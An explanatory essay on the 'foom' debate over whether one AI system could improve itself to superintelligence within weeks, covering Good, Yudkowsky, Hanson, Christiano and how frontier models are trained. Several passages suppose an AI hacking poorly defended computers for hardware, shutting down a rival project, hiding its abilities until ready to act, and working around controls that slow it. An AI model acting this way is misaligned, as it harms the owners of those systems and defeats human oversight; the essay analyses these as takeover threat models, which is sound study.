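# The foom scenario: could one AI system still improve itself to superintelligence in days or weeks?

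## What the foom scenario says and how frontier models are built

Foom is a scenario in which a single artificial intelligence (AI) system starts to improve itself and, within weeks or even hours, becomes far more capable than everything else in the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, picturing an AI as a program that could read and edit its own code. Developers instead build today's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, through months of computation on a very large number of expensive chips. The result is a file of numbers that no human or machine writes line by line. Researchers disagree about whether the foom scenario still applies to AI built this way.

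The answer matters mainly for how much warning there would be. If AI takes ten years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the world will see many models along the way, some will fail in public, and governments can write laws based on what they have seen. If the same change takes three weeks inside one company's data centre, people outside may not hear of it until it is over. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that bigger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Ord also expects AI-assisted AI research to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them.

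*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of that mismatch. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. The paper concludes that governments must prepare before a rapid rise begins. The same applies to a rise that takes a year, which is too slow to count as foom but could still outpace most legislatures. Scientific American reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, so that institutions and alignment research (work on making AI act as its makers intend) can keep up.

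### From Good's argument to foom

The idea predates the word "foom". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers makes explicit a step that Good left implicit, which is that each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one.

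Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reproduces a longer passage in which Good says the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't undermine the argument. A more serious gap is that its premises don't specify a rate of improvement. A machine that can design a better machine might design one only slightly better, or take a decade to do it. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep getting better without an explosion, because even an endless series of gains would add up to no more than twice the first.

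Foom is a much more specific claim. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange. Yudkowsky's definition, dated 1 December 2008, has three parts.

- **Fast.** The rise takes weeks or hours, where other accounts speak of years or decades.
- **Local.** It happens in one system or one project, and the rest of the world's AI does not rise along with it.
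- **Large.** The system ends up far "smarter than anything else around" and can deliver in a short time technology that would take people decades. Yudkowsky's example was full-scale molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might obtain by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround.

Yudkowsky excluded weaker readings, such as a machine with the mind of "a little Einstein" and no means of acting on the world. He also said that most critics reject the word "fast", whereas Hanson had rejected "local". These objections are separate, so evidence that settles one may not settle the other.

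### Wider ideas that go by similar names

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating foom, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion as the same thing. Recursive self-improvement is the broadest term, which means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Ord applies it to cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where they do none, to systems that improve their own files and systems that build a new AI from scratch, and even to gains that quickly fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In 2008, Yudkowsky used it in a different narrow sense, to mean an AI rewriting its own source code.

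So "recursive self-improvement has begun" can be true in Ord's sense and false in Anthropic's, and no one can infer from it, in either sense, whether foom is coming. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the phrase's sudden spread on social media to Anthropic's report, which was largely about how much code the company's engineers now produce with AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been more careful in October 2025. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes him as saying that the field had not reached "self-improving AI" but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

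An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to change the pace of events. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which all the gains come from better algorithms, code and data while the stock of chips stays the same. They do so because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while a new generation of chips takes years of manufacturing and construction. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, at whatever speed. People use these terms loosely. The discussion forum LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* describes a "soft" takeoff lasting years or decades, but also records "AI FOOM" as a casual name for takeoff in general.

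Hypothetical cases help distinguish these terms. If AI tools made researchers at every large company one and a half times as productive, and productivity then stayed at that level, that would only be recursive self-improvement in the wide sense. If AI took over nearly all the research at four rival companies, and all four made five years' progress in ten months, that would be an intelligence explosion. It would not be foom, because it took most of a year and no company pulled ahead of the others. It would be foom if one of the four made that progress in two weeks while the others made none, and ended up able to do in days what would take humanity decades. Foom is defined by the result, whatever the cause, so a single new idea that took one system from mediocre to vastly superhuman in a week would also qualify, even without a feedback loop.

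### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that encode most of its knowledge and abilities. The program that runs them is short by comparison. Making a new model means finding a new set of weights, which takes several stages.

Researchers begin with small experiments because a full-sized training run costs too much to use as a test. They train many small models, compare methods and data, and extrapolate from the results to the size they intend to build. The extrapolation can be wrong, since a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, also includes in this stage the generation of synthetic data (training material that AI writes) and the training of models that the company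 never releases.

The next step is pretraining, the largest single computation. The model starts with random weights. It receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm then compares these predictions with the text's real continuation and adjusts every weight very slightly to make that continuation more probable. The process repeats across trillions of fragments. A long computation of this kind is called a training run, and according to Chan and colleagues, one can take three months or more. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and the model's abilities result from the whole run.

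Pretraining produces a model that is good at continuing text but not yet good at carrying out tasks. Developers teach it to carry out tasks in post-training, first by training it on examples of good answers and then by applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts, say, a programming problem many times, a checker marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful kind of attempt more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of an international scientific assessment, notes that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training. This affects how fast any feedback loop could run, because a company can post-train the same model many times without redoing the pretraining.

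Developers and outside evaluators then measure what the model can do, how reliably it does it and whether it behaves dangerously. METR, an independent evaluator, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Some tests directly measure how well a model can help with AI research. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible.

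Once the weights are final, the company copies them onto many machines and runs many copies of the model at once. The copies share the same abilities, and their weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so solving a hard problem does not improve the model. The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, are scaffolds that let a model edit files and run programs. While the weights stay fixed, a programmer or a model can change the scaffold in minutes.

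All of these stages use compute, or computing power. Training compute produces the final weights, experiment compute is used to try out ideas, and inference compute runs finished models. Denain and Wu observe that the popular picture includes only training and running models, and omits the large share of compute that goes to exploration. In 2024, the final training runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development. An AI system trying to build its own successor would need inference compute to think, experiment compute to check its ideas, and training compute to turn them into new weights.

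Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same ability for less compute, such as a training technique that reaches last year's level on half the chips. Anthropic says most progress is incremental, with staff scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, come years apart. Anthropic has a stake in this description, which it offers as a reason to think that its own AI can take over much of the work.

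### Five assumptions and four positions

In 2008 Yudkowsky contrasted the slow growth of human knowledge with "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM", in which an AI changes its own program while the program is in the computer's working memory. This version of foom depends on five assumptions.

1. **The system can rewrite what makes it intelligent.** In a current model most of that lies in the weights. The scaffold is easy to edit but holds little of the ability, and a change to the training code does nothing until a training run uses it.
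2. **Gains come from insight more than from compute.** A system that can reason its way to a better design can improve on the hardware it already has. If it can find out what works only through large experiments, it has to queue for chips as human researchers do.
3. **Each round is quick.** Ord gives the name generation time to the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it. If every round needed a fresh three-month training run, a rise lasting a few weeks would not have room for even one.
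4. **Returns do not shrink too fast.** Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. For the process to keep accelerating, each round has to add enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next.
5. **One system gets far ahead before others catch up.** Rivals can copy published methods, hire staff and study a competitor's products. If they are three months behind and the rise takes a year, several systems rise more or less together.

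One assumption can be false while others hold. An AI that could not change its own weights might still train a successor, and if training were quick enough, the outcome could look much the same from outside. If the assumption about rivals were false, a very fast explosion would still be possible, but it would involve several companies.

There are four positions on these points. Yudkowsky's original position is that once an AI is good enough at designing AI, each improvement will help it make the next, and a single system will move far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or hours. Hanson and others who expect gradual change hold that minds, like cities, get better through many small gains, which spread among many builders. A third view, represented by Chan and colleagues, is that AI systems that take over the research inside AI companies could compress years of progress into months or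 less, as each generation helps build the next. The fourth is that a new kind of AI, different from today's language models and based on an idea nobody has found yet, could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly and on modest hardware.

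## The original case for a sudden explosion in one system

Yudkowsky's case for foom rests on the idea that an AI able to redesign its own thinking could use some of its inventions to improve its ability to invent. Human brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, so the same kind of mind invented farming, science and computers. Yudkowsky (2008) therefore argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that trends from human history are a poor guide to what happens once an AI can redesign its own thinking.

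### Seed AI and the feedback loop

Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Recursive self improvement* defines as an AI designed to gain intelligence mainly by improving itself. Its programmers would write a small, modestly capable program, which would then do most of the remaining work. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger explain why this once seemed a reasonable guess. They write in defence of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2003 no method of building AI worked well. It seemed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone who understood it could write a compact, clean program able to take over its own improvement.

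Yudkowsky illustrated the crucial step with a program's memory. A capable AI that writes a chess program uses its knowledge and built-in ways of thinking, but is unchanged afterwards. If it instead writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it can replace its own memory algorithm with the new one. It then remembers better while working on everything else, including its next improvement.

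Yudkowsky explained the effect of this feedback with a bond that costs $100 and pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $300 after thirty years. This total follows *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is the number of years. An owner who buys more bonds with each payment has about $1,745 after thirty years, because each year's growth depends on how much has already built up. This growth follows *dy/dt* = *my*, where *m* is now the growth rate, and the solution is the exponential curve of compound interest.

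Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving an equation like this. He used it to show that a feedback loop changes the shape of growth. A feedback loop doesn't necessarily make growth fast, so the case for an explosion within weeks or hours needs a further argument. Money at 2 per cent interest also follows the second equation, and it takes 35 years to double.

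### Why he expects a stall or an explosion

Self-improvement can stop after a few rounds. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can also rewrite itself. This makes it perhaps 50 per cent faster, but a second pass adds nothing. Eurisko, an early program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb, used the improved rules to make a few more useful revisions, and then stopped getting better. Yudkowsky argued that both programs stalled because they were far weaker than the people who wrote them and could make only a few improvements. He expected a young seed AI to stall in the same way, so programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others.

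Whether an AI's self-improvement stalls or explodes depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol *k* for this from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A nuclear reaction dies away if *k* is 0.9994 and keeps growing if it is 1.0006. An AI would keep improving at a pace that humans would find normal only if its returns diminished fast enough to prevent an explosion but not fast enough to cause a stall. Yudkowsky called this the soft-takeoff keyhole and thought it very unlikely that an AI would pass through it.

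He also drew on history. Natural selection, which has no foresight and roughly constant power, improved the brains of human ancestors at a steady or slightly rising rate. Those brains then stayed roughly the same while producing science and technology at an exponential rate or faster. If processes of roughly constant power can do this, he argued, a process that becomes more powerful as it makes improvements should either progress far faster or be too weak to get started.

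Yudkowsky (2013) described three possible outcomes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In an "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in ability takes many times more effort than the last, so reinvested gains soon shrink to nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is just above one, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the economy's growth rate. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above one and each round is short. The explosion case assumes that an AI can do much better computer science than its makers, and that it can get large gains from chips it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new factories. It also assumes that the AI can keep reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of humans, and can then use its intelligence to gain power over the physical world.

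Yudkowsky's report is less definite about time than the 2008 definition of foom. He wrote that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds. He was also unsure how capable an AI must be to start sustained self-improvement. His middle guess was well above an improved compiler and well below an AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann running fast and in many copies. He thought any particular advance had much less than a 50% chance of setting off an explosion, but that it was much more likely that one of them eventually would.

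### Apes, spare hardware and fast thought

The argument so far gives little reason to expect *k* to be large. One of Yudkowsky's reasons comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon. That did not require a brain a hundred times larger, and evolution did not slow sharply as it approached human intelligence. This is evidence against the fizzle, in which each increase in intelligence needs vastly more computation.

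Yudkowsky saw another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allows a brain to do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were of little benefit, evolution would then favor a smaller brain. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew over millions of years, which suggests that better ways of thinking made a larger brain more useful.

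An obvious reply is that humans made a one-time gain when language and writing let them build on the work of earlier generations, whereas a chimpanzee has to start almost from nothing. On that view, the Moon landing is mostly the achievement of millions of people who shared what they knew, and a somewhat better brain might add little. Yudkowsky accepted that humans had crossed thresholds of this kind but doubted that they had crossed all of them. For example, people cannot copy a skill directly from one head to another or run a thousand copies of an Einstein. The biological evidence is thin, as he acknowledged, because all the most impressive gains come from one species. It makes large returns to better mind design plausible but doesn't support a rise in weeks, since the changes took about five million years.

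Yudkowsky regarded self-improvement as the biggest reason to expect a sudden rise, but he thought spare hardware, often called a hardware overhang, could add to it. In a post the day after *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more machines. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the planned changes would take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement would also have a larger effect because it runs on far more hardware, which could be enough to make a stalling cycle of self-improvement grow instead.

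The story assumes that computers were already much more powerful than an AI would need. In a comment that December, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, and called this a rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. A frontier model needs far more computing power, and a system that already fills a large data centre cannot easily find 10,000 more data centres like it. The 2013 report considers an AI that uses huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, and argues that its algorithms are probably inefficient, so it has more to gain from improving them. That is possible, but the explosion would then depend entirely on better software rather than spare chips.

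The third support is the speed of computer thought. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can take no more than about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A 2013 processor could carry out about a hundred trillion sequential steps in a day. An AI that used this speed well might do years of human-style reasoning in an afternoon.

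Faster thinking helps less when the thinker has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky conceded that physicists who thought twice as fast would still need the same particle accelerators, and that slow instruments might hold back an intelligence explosion. He replied by picturing a whole civilisation, thinking at enormous speed inside a box with a slow internet connection, that spends its time working out how to get better instruments. He also observed that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited by their scientists' thinking, whereas astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time. Frontier AI research looks more like astronomy, because a training run can occupy its chips day and night for three months.

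### Why only one system

Yudkowsky expected a single winner mainly because of the explosion's speed, though even a very fast explosion might involve many AI systems at once. The faster an AI improves, the smaller the lead its project needs to win. If a project is seven days ahead of its nearest rival when its AI starts to improve explosively, those seven days may be enough for the AI to become able to shut the rival down.

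Yudkowsky's other reason was that AI projects would share little with one another. In the report's first example, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3, in part because China could import knowledge produced elsewhere. In its second, chimpanzees fell further behind human ancestors because they could not import the genes that were making those ancestors cleverer. Yudkowsky thought AI projects would be closer to the second example, because their designs differed so much that an improvement to one would be of no use to another.

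In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) objected that people can frame any important technology as a race with one winner, and asked for a strong argument that AI would be more like that than anything before it. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that some technologies contain "upward cliffs", where one more discovery gives its owner the option of taking over regardless of what others do, and that AI is probably one of these technologies. This answer restates the claim more than it supports it. By 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a shared rise seemed less far-fetched to him, both because of Hanson's arguments and because chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to publish the code.

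### How narrow is the keyhole?

Readers objected almost at once to the claim that AI will either stall or explode, and some of their objections are good. One reader pointed out that in *dy/dt* = *my* the constant *m* can have any value. At 0.02 a year the quantity doubles in 35 years, at 0.7 in about one year, and at 250 in about a day. The equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast growth or make the values in between unlikely. The narrow range between stalling and exploding comes from *k*, which determines only whether growth continues. The speed depends on both *k* and how long each round takes.

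Yudkowsky's own favourite example shows that one slow ingredient is enough to keep growth manageable if the loop can't do without it. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appear only after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. According to Yudkowsky, the same *k* without the delay would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The range of *k* in which this works is very narrow, from 1 to about 1.006, yet operators routinely keep power reactors near it by moving control rods. Yudkowsky answers that uranium does not try to push the rods out, whereas an AI with goals would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. That is a serious point about an AI that already has the freedom and skill to do so, but it doesn't show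 that a way around always exists.

Another objection was that diminishing returns may set in early. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on LessWrong, notes that a program running at 25 per cent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. This is true of a program that does a fixed job, but Yudkowsky was thinking of new designs that do the job differently, and the post itself says that the biggest gains in programming come from choosing the right general method. He also thought that human minds are so far from the best possible design that any ceiling must be a long way above them.

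A third complaint was that Yudkowsky was inconsistent, because he said nobody could calculate the course of such an explosion but still excluded one that took six months. He replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects the relevant passages, includes a second comparison from the same exchange. Just as most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for people, most possible speeds are far below or far above human speed, so an AI will probably be much slower or much faster than people.

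As another reader objected in 2008, AI progress begins at human speed, because human researchers do the early work and human factories make the chips. The comparison is therefore unfair, since it treats the speed of AI progress as a random draw from everything that is physically possible. Progress that accelerates from human speed has to pass through all the speeds in between, and the important question is how long that takes. Suppose the pace of research first doubles in a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first five doublings take about 23 months, and all the rest, however many there are, fit into the next 23 days. The world would then have almost two years of visible acceleration followed by something very like foom.

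Yudkowsky has since offered one piece of evidence from practice. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Yudkowsky said that a close match would surprise him most, since an AI is usually either much worse or much better than the best humans. AlphaGo won four games to one. The result suggests that an AI can pass through the human range quickly, at least in Go, but human engineers made the improvements, so it isn't evidence of what happens when an AI does the engineering. The wiki page describes the keyhole argument as still puzzling, and notes that mathematical models of takeoff typically produce a gradual one.

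### The answer to deep learning

Frontier models are large neural networks trained by deep learning. No one planned to build a seed AI this way. LessWrong's page on seed AI lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder.

A reader had raised the problem in December 2008. The reader wrote that a real AI's code would probably be short and already efficient, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that not even the AI could understand. This did not rule out a hard takeoff, the reader added, because the AI could still build a better AI. Yudkowsky's 2013 definition includes that case, since it covers an AI that rewrites its code, one that writes a successor or an entirely new system, and one that earns money to rent more computers. So the argument doesn't require an AI to edit itself. But without self-editing, the reason to expect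 each round to take minutes is gone, because a successor needs a training run.

Soares and Bensinger defend the recursive self-improvement argument as a reply to views that were common around 2008. Most people who discussed advanced AI then, they write, held that it was impossible, that it would not get far beyond humans, or that economic growth would carry on much as before. They say the important conclusion, which they still consider true, was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, and that seed AI was only Yudkowsky's best guess at how this would happen.

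They concede that the first powerful AI may be so complicated and untidy that it learns to do something catastrophic, such as building nanotechnology, before it learns to improve itself. They call this the big change in their view over the preceding decade. They also accept that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning would go. At a conference in January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead to human-level AI at between 10 and 40 per cent.

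A commenter under the post disputed this history, saying that MIRI's earlier incarnation, the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI, so the idea was a plan as well as a debating point. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The objection is strong, and it matters beyond the historical record because foom is a stronger claim than "AI will leave humans far behind". Foom also says that this will happen in one system within weeks. Soares and Bensinger cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, as a vindication. AlphaZero did become far better than any human by playing against itself, which supports the weaker claim. It leaves the case for foom unchanged, because its designers wrote the training method and the program never changed it.

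Yudkowsky and Soares made their fullest case for a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online supplement, the first chapter covers whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. Elsewhere in the supplement, they start from chess programs, which are already superhuman at one thing, and ask what will happen when AI is superhuman at scientific discovery, persuasion and strategic planning. That question is just as pressing if companies take ten years of ever larger training runs to reach such an AI, so the book's warning could be right even if foom never happens.

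## The case for gradual and widely shared progress

Hanson thought AI could change the world quickly. When he debated Yudkowsky in 2008, he thought past trends pointed to a shift, some time in the next century, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. An economy that doubles every fifteen years would then double in eight weeks or less. The shift itself would take several years. But Hanson doubted that a single project could go through it alone while the rest of the world stayed the same.

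### Why Hanson doubted that one project could win

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to stay closed until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up their own improvement. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

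Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually build up among a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the tools got better while the brains using them stayed the same. That is a good reply to the analogy, but it doesn't address Hanson's explanation, because an AI that can redesign itself may still need thousands of small fixes that can be discovered only through use.

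The two men eventually traced their disagreement to what Hanson called architecture and content. Architecture is the basic design of a mind, and content is all the smaller, separable material that fills it, including facts, skills and habits of attention. If AI improves mostly by gathering content, and developers build to common standards, the whole industry may grow very quickly, but one project can't easily get far ahead of the others. To do that, it would need a long run of powerful insights into architecture, each helping it find the next before anyone else does.

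Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective. He thought this was far too little, because an AI would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude to go from weaker than one human to stronger than the whole world. Yudkowsky thought that figure was far too high. He pictured some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would need two to six more orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology. A millionfold gain is six orders of magnitude, so Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough by Yudkowsky's estimate. Neither had a way to measure how much growth a takeover needs or how many such insights exist.

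Hanson also pointed to three large and lasting increases in the rate of growth in history, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought all three came mainly from better ways of spreading innovations. He also thought the gains were shared more widely each time, since chimpanzees could not copy human language but latecomers to farming and industry could copy what worked.

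Three events are a small sample from which to infer a trend. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later essay in which Hanson infers that the next transition would take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with an AI's goals. It asks what rule of inference allows this. The question is fair, because the earlier transitions ran at the speed of human thought and Yudkowsky's argument is that the next one may not.

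Hanson stated the objection most clearly in 2014, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can overtake the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Self-improvement alone doesn't explain how it could, because better software also helps outsiders write better software. Secrecy stops rivals from copying the project's improvements, but the project then loses the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson expects the same of intelligence, which he regards as a name for being good at many different mental tasks.

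In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), Hanson describes firms as existing superintelligences that improve only slowly. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* quotes the further point that a runaway AI would have to be extremely good at managing its own enormous internal coordination problems.

These arguments are strongest against the small basement project that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. They are weaker against a company that owns a large share of the world's best chips and employs many of its best AI researchers, although several such companies now have models of similar ability.

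### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Both men made side predictions that can now be checked against the results of deep learning. One reasonable way to compare their views is by how much those results would have surprised someone who believed each one.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
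| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of scanned human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky was right |
| Will an improvement to one AI work in others? | Rarely | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson was right |
| Can AIs share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Disputed |
| Does progress depend more on ideas or on hardware? | Ideas | Hardware and content | Mostly Hanson |
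| Does AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Much less than people think | Yes, a great deal | Mixed |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Disputed |

Both men were wrong about deep learning, in different ways. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks and thought people mostly had no good reason to hope they could build AI without understanding intelligence. He made fun of an acquaintance who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, comparing the money to a big rock to hit the problem with. No one has spent that much, but developers built today's models largely by running fairly simple methods on far more hardware, and they still understand only a little of how the models work.

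Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, but pretraining comes close to that combination. As late as 2014 he expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know. Models do this by training on trillions of words of human writing, whereas Hanson expected people to type the knowledge in by hand.

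The strongest evidence on the other side is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human knowledge matters little. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly. The most general models still start by training on human writing, though reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of their abilities.

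People who have revisited the debate disagree most about how much AI projects can share with each other. Engineers can connect an image model to a language model, or merge two versions of the same model by averaging their weights. Averaging works only if both versions had the same starting point and early training, and companies mostly train new models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Methods and outputs spread much more easily. A technique that improves one Transformer usually improves others, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers. This is the kind of sharing that matters for foom, because it lets rivals catch up.

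Some readers also defend Yudkowsky on hardware, arguing that researchers in 2008 could have gone a long way on the machines of the time if they had had today's papers. They may be right, but someone who believed his guess that a desktop computer would be enough would not have expected the huge growth in computing that followed.

Hanson was somewhat more accurate on the predictions that bear on foom, since his worst errors were about which kind of AI would arrive first. But all these predictions are about the years before AI can do AI research by itself, and the two men disagreed most about what happens after that.

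### Christiano's version and his test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, the central idea is that anyone who can build an impressive thing this year could probably have built a slightly worse version last year. If many people are competing to build it and the worse version is still worth money, somebody will build the worse version first.

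Christiano applies this to AI research. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. Research first goes a little faster, then a good deal faster, and it needs very little human labour before it needs none. The feedback loop does eventually produce runaway growth, but the acceleration starts early and takes years.

As a test, Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete period of four years before it first doubles within a single year, and over eight years before it does so within two. World output now grows at just under 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year. The prediction would come true if successive doublings took sixteen, eight, four, two and one years, and would fail if growth stayed at 3 per cent until an AI doubled output within months.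 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The test is clear, but it measures the economy rather than AI. An intelligence explosion inside a few companies could finish before world output changed much. The prediction would then fail even if no single system had pulled ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky similarly worried that regulators can keep useful products such as self-driving cars off the market for years but cannot hold back an AI that does not ask for permission. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it is ready to act. In either case, output could look normal until the end.

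Yudkowsky also thought that steady progress on a measure can hide a sudden jump in what matters. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Language models have behaved a little like this. Their errors in predicting text fell steadily, but nobody could say beforehand how low the errors had to get before the models became useful. Christiano answered that he would also predict gradual progress in whatever measure Yudkowsky cared about more, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does.

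Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump was the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make them enormously better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy change that would make their product ten times better. This is a good reply, and Yudkowsky partly accepted it but still expected a fast takeoff.

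He answered that self-improvement is a feedback loop, and that feedback loops do not behave smoothly. As in his nuclear comparison, a tiny difference decides whether they die out or grow. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their minds to building AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by evolutionary standards. He argued that the stage when AI is mediocre at improving itself might therefore last a month, or an hour.

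On this point events have favoured Christiano. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex, then a model that wrote short pieces of code, probably made AI research slightly easier. Five years later AI does much more of the work and people still direct it, so the mediocre stage has lasted years. Yudkowsky can reply that the threshold is still ahead, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, that requires a long stretch in which better AI adds almost nothing to research, followed by a sudden leap, and he offered little evidence for such a pattern.

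The history of technology doesn't settle how likely a large jump is. Katja Grace and colleagues found ten in the 38 trends they examined, but they had deliberately looked for trends that might contain some. Several jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. For example, the first aircraft able to cross the Atlantic nonstop was already much faster than any ship.

### The 2021 exchange

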